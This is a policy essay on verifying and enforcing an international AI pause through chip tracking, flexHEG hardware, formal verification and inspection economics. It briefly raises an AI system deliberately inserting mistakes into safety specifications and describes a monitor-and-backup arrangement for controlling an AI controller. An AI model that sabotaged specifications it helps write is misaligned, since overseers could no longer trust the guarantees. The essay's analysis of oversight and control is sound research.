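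The second stage of Cotton's bill was closer to what a pause needs, because it could have led from locating chips to checking what they were computing, and perhaps to controlling them. Within a year, Commerce and the Defense Department would study ways to prevent tampering, verify what chips were computing and change how illegally acquired chips worked. They would also estimate the cost of defeating these methods on a large scale. Commerce could then make suitable methods compulsory within another two years.

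Eight members of the House introduced their own version a week later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan also recommended location verification. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited the plan in support of the bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

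The requirement then became weaker. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2025) in August gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, but its version doesn't require chipmakers to add tracking technology or a remote off-switch. It also counts some existing business practices as security mechanisms and lets Commerce waive some rules, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

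Timed replies became one option among about four, and Commerce could choose "periodic" inspections instead. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that owners could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism is sound, and a criminal case from the same month supports it. American prosecutors allege that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, that some $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks, and that the smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026). A replica that fools someone counting servers still can't sign a random number with the missing chip's key.

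More evidence of smuggling came out in the autumn. In September the research group C4ADS (2026) described routes into China through universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Servers containing Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips were also reportedly found in Shanghai, and in late November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters there was "no evidence" of such smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

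Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected smuggling. He returned 11 days later. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, said the scandal had increased support for it among his colleagues, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

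On 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to add the bill to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. It is not yet law, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so Commerce may still be able to accept chip counts instead of location tracking. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline, the rule might not apply until the end of 2027, more than two and a half years after Cotton proposed it. That is slow for a measure that needs no new hardware and has met almost no opposition in Congress.

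### Nvidia's own tracking software

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in an interview that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

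However, Nvidia had already built something similar. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, a program that customers install on their own servers to monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. According to Exame, it can also estimate which country a chip is in from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, it can confirm by attestation that the hardware is genuine. TecnoAndroid mentions no such check for the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

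At first customers could decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling. By early November 2026 Nvidia required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, which get preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face questions in the House, Nvidia said it would require some specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the software for Commerce Department audits. It also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

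Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the program doesn't send data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. A smuggler wouldn't install the program, so it will mostly produce evidence about companies that want to show they are obeying the rules. Investigators could still learn something if a cloud company bought 10,000 chips and could account for only 7,000.

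### The dispute over kill switches and back doors

A back door is a hidden way into a device, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* extends this objection to location checks. Other critics compare the checks to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encryption hardware with built-in access for officials.

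The CAIS Action Fund, a group that supports the Act, replies that chips already transmit plenty of data about temperature and power use, so location software would be a small addition. It also objects to the industry's demand that the technology first be validated "at a global deployment scale", since that would require deploying it. IAPS stresses that timed replies let owners make claims others can check, but don't let anyone monitor a chip without the owner's cooperation.

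The supporters have the better argument on the narrow question. A chip can sign a random number without accepting commands that change what it does and without revealing its owner's data. The software could contain a bug, but so could the monitoring software that Nvidia already distributes.

Still, opponents have good reason to expect that kill switches will come next. Cotton's original bill asked for a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips. IAPS describes "region locking", in which a chip stops working, or its connections slow down, if nobody can verify its location. Reuters reported that in May 2025 Foster already wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. Infobae reports that he plans to introduce a bill next year that would require every advanced chip to verify its operating licence. That would resemble Aguirre's licensing scheme, except that the American government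 alone would decide who gets a licence.

Chinese officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. During the November scandal, China's foreign ministry dismissed the spying allegations as baseless and accused Washington of using the affair as a pretext for tighter restrictions, according to ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*. China has an obvious interest in chips that nobody can track, but its security concern is also reasonable because American lawmakers have openly discussed disabling chips that reach China.

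### Why a pause needs more than the seller's trust

For export control, only the United States has to believe the replies. A buyer in Malaysia can distrust the whole system and still accept it as a condition of getting the chips. Cotton's bill also suggested that security mechanisms could lead to larger shipments and simpler approval, which gives buyers a reason to offer assurances of their own. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced an assurance framework in February 2026.

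In a pause, China would have to believe signed replies from American chips in American buildings. It could trust the timing fairly easily by running its own landmark servers, but the keys would be harder to trust because an American company vouches for them. If Washington had copies of the keys, it could move 10,000 chips to a secret site while a small computer in the declared data centre signed their replies. The United States would have the same worry about keys in Chinese chips.

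The Act would also miss most of the chips that matter in a pause. Cotton's text covers only chips that go abroad, so those in American data centres wouldn't need location checks. Few chips with the new checks would lawfully reach China either. Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200 there, and the same defence bill is due to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Chinese data centres would mostly contain Chinese chips, older American chips and smuggled ones.

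Some of the practical work could still help a pause. Commerce would learn how often compliant owners' chips reply late, how other owners try to cheat, and how to keep a large register up to date. This experience would be useful because, according to Ansari, the mechanisms a treaty most needs, such as counting computation on the chip, are the least mature. If the final law keeps the study of workload verification, it could also fund research that a treaty would need.

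But the Act will probably make it harder for the two governments to trust each other, since China is unlikely to accept a device as part of a pause if that device began as a way to deny it computing power. The Act would also give Chinese companies another reason to choose domestic chips, leaving a larger share of the world's computing power outside any system the United States had built.

The United States could limit this damage by applying the same checks to chips at home, letting Chinese experts examine the design, and accepting Chinese landmark servers near its data centres. It could ask China to do the same with Chinese chips. Cotton's bill contains no such exchange, and many of its supporters in Congress want to keep an advantage over China.

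## Which could be ready first, the hardware or verified AI

A flexHEG needs a new device as well as a new rule, so it is likely to take longer than location checks. How long depends on what counts as ready, which could mean anything from a laboratory demonstration to control over nearly all the world's AI chips.

### What "ready" means

The hardware must go through four steps. First, engineers build a prototype that does the whole job, including counting, signing and responding to tampering. Then hostile experts attack the design until they stop finding ways in. Next, manufacturers fit the device to new chips. Eventually, so few uncontrolled chips remain that nobody could train a frontier model on them. A good prototype might persuade governments to negotiate, but the hardware can't hold a pause by itself until the uncontrolled chips are nearly gone.

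Verified AI has three matching steps. The first is a proof that a single component, such as one program, meets its specification. The second is a proof that a whole AI system is safe in a narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid. That proof has to cover the grid as well as the software. The third is a guarantee for a general system that people can give almost any task. A pause meant to last until provably safe AI is ready can't end before the third step is complete.

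The hardware could come before verified AI and still be too late. If the chips were under control in 2034 and a general guarantee arrived in 2045, the hardware would be eleven years early, but too late to stop somebody from training a dangerous system in 2030.

### A small program with a short specification

The main reason to expect the hardware first is that a guarantee processor runs a small program, and people already know how to prove small programs correct. Suppose the processor stores a running total C of FLOP used and enforces a cap L. Before each batch of work, it calculates that the batch will take w FLOP. It allows the batch only if C + w is no more than L, and then adds w to C. The specification is that C never exceeds L. This holds for any number of batches, because C starts at zero and no permitted batch can take it past L.

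A proof about the real program has to cover details that this sketch leaves out. For example, the programmer might store C as an ordinary 64-bit number, which can't go above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. An H100 at 40 per cent of full speed performs that many operations in about 13 hours, and C then goes back to zero. A tester who ran the device for an afternoon wouldn't notice the mistake, but nobody could validly prove that the program meets its specification, because the program's addition doesn't always match the addition in the specification.

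The specification can be wrong too. If it requires only that C stays within the cap while the device is switched on, a program that resets C at every restart will satisfy it, and the owner can train past the cap by restarting. But experts from rival states can read a specification of this length in full and argue about every line.

Researchers have proved much larger programs correct than this counter, including seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof was published in 2009. In the 2010s DARPA, the American military research agency, put verified software into real vehicles in a project called HACMS. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's programme, reports that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on systems that included a helicopter. Dalrymple concludes from HACMS that in software "the defender just wins" when attacker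 and defender are both as capable as possible. Petrie and Aarne report that the security code on the small processors inside Nvidia's AI chips already appears to be formally verified.

Plenty of software still has to be proved correct. seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its first proof took about 20 person-years. A guarantee processor built on seL4 might also need verified drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls other hardware. Dalrymple says adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them would take a great deal of labour, though AI might do some of it.

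The proof also assumes that w is the true amount of work, that the factory built the circuit as designed and that nobody has opened the casing. Dalrymple divides the flexHEG into six engineering problems, including the casing's sensors, the mechanism that disables the chip and the encrypted links between devices. He says that not all of them are solved. Software is therefore unlikely to be what delays the hardware.

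### The prototypes forecast for 2025

In August 2024 the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if a consolidated research effort were funded. The memo offered no funding, but it said that funders would probably come forward and invited interested teams to send a page or two about their plans.

By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne could cite one flexHEG prototype, which measured a chip's power use in fine detail. Three months later, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a survey by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), gave hardware-enabled limits on computing its lowest grade, reserved for technology without even a functional prototype. In April 2026 Ansari still placed the flexHEG at level 2 or 3 on the nine-level readiness scale. No public demonstration of a complete device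 is known as of December 2026, though a company or a government may have built one privately.

The forecast therefore seems not to have come true, but the condition it depended on was probably not met. A later IFP essay, written by one of the people behind the flexHEG reports, still proposes a dedicated programme costing about $30 million over three years, with the aim of reaching level 5 or 6, which means a prototype that works in realistic conditions. The hope in the memo was to reach level 7 or above after about 16 months, so the newer plan allows more than twice the time for a less mature result. The essay also argues that industry is unlikely to build the technology without public money, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

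Even people who are unsure about slowing AI down want this work to go faster. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues made verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties" one of seven areas where the American government should act. They probably wouldn't have recommended this if a large programme were already under way.

Governments do fund related hardware. The American defence department's GUARD project is meant to prototype a secure GPU for small devices in the field, according to DoD's *Secure Edge* (2025). The GPU should resist outside interference and keep its data from leaking. Some of these protections might carry over to a flexHEG, but they are designed to serve the chip's owner, whom a flexHEG would have to resist to enforce a pause.

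The low grades are weaker evidence than they look. Ansari worked from published reports, took the more cautious rating where the reports disagreed, and relied partly on Barnett and colleagues, so his verdict isn't independent of theirs. Grades can also change quickly once a manufacturer wants the product. In July 2025, for example, Barnett and colleagues also gave their lowest grade to hardware-enabled location tracking, and five months later Nvidia introduced software that can estimate which country a chip is in.

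### Estimates for the remaining steps

Petrie and Aarne describe how an outside group could spend $10 million to $100 million developing a casing, a guarantee processor, a detailed record of what the chips compute and automatic checks on that record. Their estimates for these parts total 42 to more than 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them into one device. A team of 30 could do this work in about one and a half to three years if no part had to wait for another. A device that only counted FLOP could probably skip much of the detailed record, which accounts for about 24 of the person-years.

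However, the casing in this plan would only show tampering, so the device could verify claims but not enforce limits. Petrie and Aarne leave a casing that disables the chip for a possible separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security may be better able to judge whether such a casing is feasible.

| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Complete prototype | By the end of 2025, given a consolidated effort | The flexHEG memo, August 2024 |
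| Prototype that works in realistic conditions | Three years | IFP, 2025 or later |
| Casing that shows tampering | One to three years | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| Device added to chips through firmware or extra parts | Two to four years, if it fits easily | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| Device built into all leading chip designs | One to four years | Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 |
| Metering developed by leading chip companies | 18 months to four years | Ansari, April 2026, from an earlier report |
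| New chips displace older ones in frontier training | A further 2.7 to 3.9 years | Petrie and Aarne, using Epoch AI's data |
| Wide enough deployment | A further four years | Ansari, from the same earlier report |

Built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work, according to Petrie and Aarne's figures, or 5.5 to 8 years according to Ansari's. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the two ranges together would run from the autumn of 2030 to the start of 2035. The estimates agree well, but they aren't fully independent, because Ansari relies on an earlier report that Aarne co-wrote. Petrie and Aarne call their design time a rough guess, since Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules.

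If manufacturers instead waited for IFP's three-year programme to finish, Petrie and Aarne's range would run from late 2033 to the end of 2037. Ansari warns that governments may not have that long. They can impose such devices only while a handful of companies make the world's advanced chips, and China is working hard to end its dependence on them.

The table has no row for a device that has survived attacks by a state's laboratories, because nobody has published a firm estimate of how long that would take. Ansari quotes an earlier flexHEG report, which says only that high physical security "could take several years". If testers found a serious flaw after production had begun, manufacturers might have to redesign the device and start replacing chips again.

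Inference-only chips might reach production sooner. Barnett and colleagues give them a middle grade, which means a prototype exists but needs significant work. In the 2025 estimate in section 6, they were one to four years away.

### The chips made before the mandate

Suppose governments require the device on every new AI chip. When the mandate takes effect, the world's chips have the combined capacity of 20 million H100s, and that total then doubles every year.

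| Years after the mandate | Total capacity, in H100s | Share without the device | Capacity without the device, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 100% | 20 million |
| 1 | 40 million | 50% | 20 million |
| 2 | 80 million | 25% | 20 million |
| 3 | 160 million | 12.5% | 20 million |

After two years the old chips are only a quarter of the stock but, as Scher and colleagues pointed out, just as useful to a cheat. If a state had hidden 1 per cent of them, those 200,000 chips could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 17 days, whether in the first year or the third. Faster growth in the stock would lower the old chips' share without slowing that run. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI's finding that Nvidia's installed computing power was doubling every ten months, which would bring the old share down to 19 per cent after two years.

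The estimate that an old generation of chips becomes useless for frontier development in 2.7 to 3.9 years assumes that the largest training runs keep growing. A pause would stop that growth. A cheat who wants to go a little beyond a fixed cap needs no more chips in the fourth year than in the first, and better algorithms may let it manage with fewer. Old chips would therefore remain dangerous for longer under a pause than the estimate suggests.

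The old chips would eventually wear out, but slowly. If a tenth of those still working failed each year, 59 per cent would be left after five years. To remove the danger sooner, governments would have to collect the chips, fit devices to them or keep them under inspection.

Delay before the mandate is harmful for the same reason. If governments decided today and the first protected chips arrived a year later, the uncontrolled stock would grow from 20 million to 40 million. If the chips took four years, it would reach 320 million. Unless governments stopped production while they waited, the slow end of Petrie and Aarne's design estimate would therefore leave inspectors eight times as much hardware to find as the fast end.

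Petrie and Aarne wanted the flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027 because companies planned enormous data centres for 2025 to 2030, and developers might still be using those buildings and chips afterwards. There was no public prototype at the end of 2026, so that target looks unachievable. Firmware, despite its weaknesses, is the most likely way to get any such mechanism onto those chips.

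### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Verified AI has fallen behind its plans as well. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) promised to demonstrate AI that would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027, according to Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as its director. Full success would have produced a verified system for one kind of job, with a general system still to come.

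In November 2025 ARIA dropped the part of the programme for training specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for, and that ARIA would probably have found no applicant worth funding. Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the training went to mathematical tools instead. She reports that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

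Dalrymple's new candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and air traffic control once sent messages over private wires but now often use the internet. A firewall decides which messages to let through, and a proof could show that it never passes an unauthorised one. That would be valuable, but the firewall is a component and need not contain any AI. An AI system would write the program and its proof, and the proof would not cover that system's later behaviour.

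Ammann still hopes to move on to systems that act in the physical world. One design she describes combines a main controller with a monitor and a simple backup. For the tank in the first section, an AI system could run the valve to maximise the factory's output, while a monitor tracked the pressure and handed control to the simple program at 9.5 bar. Engineers could prove the arrangement safe without understanding the AI, because the proof would depend on the monitor and the backup. This works because shutting the valve is always safe and the gauge shows when to do it. A chatbot could always refuse to answer, but it has no such gauge, so the monitor would have to recognise harmful advice, which is the original problem.

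Dalrymple now expects AI to become good at formal reasoning sooner than he once did, which improves the prospects for proofs. But after its change of course, the programme starts with software instead of an AI system in charge of something, which sets back the timetable for verified AI. Neither version of the plan gives a date for a general guarantee. Some of the new work could help the chips first, since Ammann's list of possible applications includes proofs about processors and their firmware.

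### Faster proofs without a world model

AI has become much better at writing formal proofs. Ammann cites a *Nature* paper from November 2025 on AI that writes them at the level of the mathematics olympiad. She also cites a model that reproduced a 16,000-line program on its own, which would have taken human engineers between 2 and 17 weeks. That model wrote code, not a proof, but a long proof requires similarly sustained work. If AI could do the 20 person-years of work behind seL4 in a few weeks, proving a component correct would become almost routine.

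AI may also help find guarantees for systems that contain neural networks. Ammann thinks it may be impractical to write an ordinary proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She suggests looking for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. The 9.8 bar limit in the tank example serves as a certificate, because with it nobody has to consider every possible history of the tank. A grid has far too many variables to draw such a boundary by hand, so researchers train a second network to represent it. A checker then confirms that the grid can't cross the boundary.

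But the checker needs equations for the grid, and nobody has such equations for most of the physical world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argued in August 2024 that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with the rules, he wrote, a prover would need accurate data about starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. He found it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification had mostly dismissed limits that engineers had understood for decades.

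In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that proving a molecule can't harm people would require a model of the human body down to its chemistry, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. His objection applies to Tegmark and Omohundro's design software, which would withhold any virus design that lacked a safety proof. He likes using AI to write verified software, but says it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also thinks that developers who limited themselves to verified tools would lose to developers of general AI.

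Defenders of formal methods accept many of Dickson's specific points but draw a different conclusion. They agree that engineers rarely use these methods and that this is some evidence of serious obstacles. But they think the past is a poor guide, because they expect the coming decade to bring far more dangerous opponents and AI that makes proofs easy to produce. They have been right that proofs would get easier. Dickson's objection, though, is about the statement to be proved, and even a much faster prover would need someone to supply the rules of biology.

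Defenders can also avoid some of the modelling by choosing more modest specifications. For example, a laboratory machine could be limited to making things on an approved list, and proving that it stays within the list requires no model of biology. This approach helps less with more general systems, because people want those for jobs that nobody has listed in advance.

Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, people will have to examine the specifications and assumptions more carefully, because the remaining mistakes will be there. An AI system that helps write the specification could introduce such mistakes, accidentally or deliberately. She therefore considers it an open question how much the work can depend on AI, and whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

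Dickson's argument hardly affects the program that counts FLOP, which needs no theory of chemistry or of people. It does affect the casing, because proving that nobody can open it unnoticed would require a complete list of physical attacks. Dalrymple thinks such a list should be possible, since anything that reaches the chip has to cross the surface around it and signals weaken with distance. Modelling these attacks is a much smaller problem than modelling human behaviour, but he offers this argument as a reason for hope, and nobody has produced the list.

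### AI that helps with chips and with attacks

The AI that speeds up proofs can also speed up chip design, but it would shorten only part of the hardware's timetable. If AI halved the one to four years that Petrie and Aarne allow for getting the device into new designs, their total would fall only from between 3.7 and 7.9 years to between 3.2 and 5.9, because replacing old chips would take as long as before. Factories would still need months to make each chip, and inspectors would still have to visit buildings. Work on verified AI is mostly mathematics and software, so it could speed up far more if AI learned to do all of it.

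Attackers would also have AI's help. Fist and colleagues write that AI's abilities are doubling every seven months in software development and every five in cybersecurity. A device designed in 2027 might still be in use in 2035, when attackers would have tools that its designers couldn't test against. Those tools could find flaws in the unproved parts of the chip, or cheaper ways to disturb its voltage at the right moment, though they couldn't overturn a valid proof about the software. The firmware version would be especially exposed. Better AI would help less with opening thousands of casings, since technicians would still have to handle each one.

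Published estimates therefore suggest that most frontier chips would have the device by the early or middle 2030s if manufacturers start soon, though older chips would still need to be dealt with. Verified AI is far ahead in components and may soon have its first narrow systems. For a general guarantee to come before the hardware, researchers would need a trustworthy model of human behaviour and a specification that people could agree on within about eight years. AI might do that research, but a system capable of it would probably be one that the pause was meant to delay.

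## How long a hardware-enforced pause could last

If hardware controlled most frontier chips by 2035 and a general safety guarantee arrived in 2045, the hardware would have to enforce the pause for ten years. Two trends would weaken it in that time, even if nobody opened a casing or stole a key. Training becomes more efficient, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. And if factories keep making training-capable chips, a state that decides to cheat has more of them to use.

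### A cap that has to keep falling

Suppose the parties want to forbid a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability by two-thirds every year. After five years, training an equally capable model would take 1/243 (1/3⁵) as much computation, or about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The cap would have to fall to that level to keep forbidding such models. By the 6 × N × D rule, that much computation is enough to train a model with 20 billion parameters on about 3.4 trillion tokens, so the lower cap would also forbid some fairly modest models for science or business.

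The threefold yearly rate is an assumption, and the image-recognition study that Aguirre cites found a factor of 2.5. The table adds two slower rates, which a pause might achieve if it also slowed research, and shows how many H100s could reach each cap in a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap after 5 years (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in a year | Cap after 10 years (FLOP) | H100s to reach it in a year |
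|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| 2 times | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 250 | 9.8 × 10²² | 8 |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 1.0 × 10²² | 1 |
| 3 times | 4.1 × 10²³ | 33 | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1, in seven weeks |

On the first day of the pause, a cheat would need about 7,900 H100s to train the forbidden model in a year. Satellites might miss a site of that size, but electricity records or an informer could reveal it. Hardly anything would reveal 33 chips. The MIRI draft lets people keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At the threefold rate, those 16 could train the model in a year after less than six years of the pause. At 1.5 times a year, the pause would have to last about 15 years before they could.

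Quarterly flexHEG updates could keep up with any of these rates, but only on chips that have the device.

The table may exaggerate what someone cheating with very few chips could do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work showing that several of the most important new methods help by different amounts in small and large training runs. If much of the gain appears only in large runs, somebody with 33 chips won't get the full 243-fold saving.

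### Would a pause slow the research?

A compute cap by itself would leave a lot of research untouched. Scher, also the first author of the MIRI draft, reports an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. That is around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP wouldn't affect such experiments.

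Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to find out which to keep. A pause would make these large tests much harder to run. It isn't publicly known how much that would slow progress.

Even a very strict pause would not stop all AI progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers requiring AI companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. Under that rule, people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently, and companies might generate training data in advance for use after the pause.

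Governments could also ban the research itself. Scher guesses informally that if frontier AI research became a crime, effort on it would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on whether people believe governments would enforce the ban.

If a ban cut research effort to a tenth, progress would probably fall by less than that, since the remaining researchers would try the most promising ideas first. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, it would fall to nearly a third of its earlier level, and a threefold yearly gain would become about 1.4-fold. After ten years the cap would have to fall to about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 2 × 10²¹. Such a ban would therefore help sustain a long pause more than almost any improvement in the chips.

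This estimate assumes that people do the research. Scher thinks the number of people worth watching is probably in the tens of thousands, which is small enough for governments to monitor. But he expects AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones run on consumer hardware.

### What chips can do to limit research

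Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research. Most focus on people and organisations, for example through whistleblower rewards, interviews, resident auditors, international search warrants and sting operations. Five depend on monitoring declared chips.

Reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters is probably the most useful of the five. A cheat might discover a better training method on a few hidden chips, but would want a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be under inspection. Automated reviewers would check that each run used only methods that were already known or had no bearing on frontier AI. This would require the flexHEG's detailed record of operations, not just its FLOP count.

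Inspectors could also run classifiers on every prompt and response to catch AI research in progress. But users might disguise the work, and the classifiers would have to read private conversations on nearly every relevant chip. Another method is to let chips run only approved models that can't do AI research. However, nobody can currently establish an upper limit on what a model can do, and Scher admits that the closest precedent, the digital locks on films and software, has a poor record. The other two methods are to check training data for forbidden improvements and to look for patterns of chip activity that suggest experiments.

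None of the five reaches secret data centres. Scher considers these the hardest problem, especially once AI can do the research, because a cheat would then need chips but no human experts. Hardware can therefore make a new method hard to use at scale, but it does much less to stop someone from discovering it.

The code review could also hinder the development of verified AI. A new kind of model, designed so that people can prove things about it, would need a new training method, which is what the reviewers would be looking for. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should ban. The parties would have to write an exemption for safety work and find experts whom both sides trusted to apply it.

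### Why growing compute shortens the response window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of continued chip production in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes on the first day, it takes 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It needs more than six months because most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader already knows, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

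Computing power doubles every six months throughout the pause. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the two countries stays the same, but a breakout that starts later crosses it faster. A breakout takes 8.6 months if it starts after one year of pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

The follower also has to decide whether to cheat. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in a race worth 1 to each. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, cheating is worth about 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. To deter cheating, inspections therefore need at least a 32 per cent chance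 of exposing a breakout before it reaches the frontier.

As a breakout gets faster, inspectors have less time and must search harder, which costs more. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so neither will spend more than that on inspections:

| Months into the pause | Months a breakout needs | Average months inspectors may take to expose one | Cost of inspections to each country | Worth paying? |
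|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 | No |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when a breakout needs only 6.9 months. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the two countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, because this makes the pause safer and worth more to both. If inspections cost half as much, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. The example stops there because a breakout started after that point could not succeed before the pause's scheduled end at month 36.

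These months are illustrations based on assumed values, and Gan says they are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. He has no evidence for the values he puts on survival and strategic control. Small changes in the assumptions change the date a lot. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the date moves to month 10.9. If inspections cost twice as much, or if the follower has as much compute as the leader, the agreement can't begin at all. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from his own simulation of AI development, cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

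Gan also counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen frontier. In his simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses all human experts. The breakout wouldn't be decisive if all that mattered were who reached that level first.

Some of his other assumptions favour the agreement. He requires enough inspection to deter a rational cheat, but at that level a breakout that happens anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. Cutting this to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and would impose a burden on each country more than three times as large as its gain from cooperating. A government that feared an irrational rival would want much more monitoring than the model requires.

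### The five years in Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out Plan A, a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't predict. In Gan's account of it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, instead describes about ten years at that level, though it also puts the next stage around 2040. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

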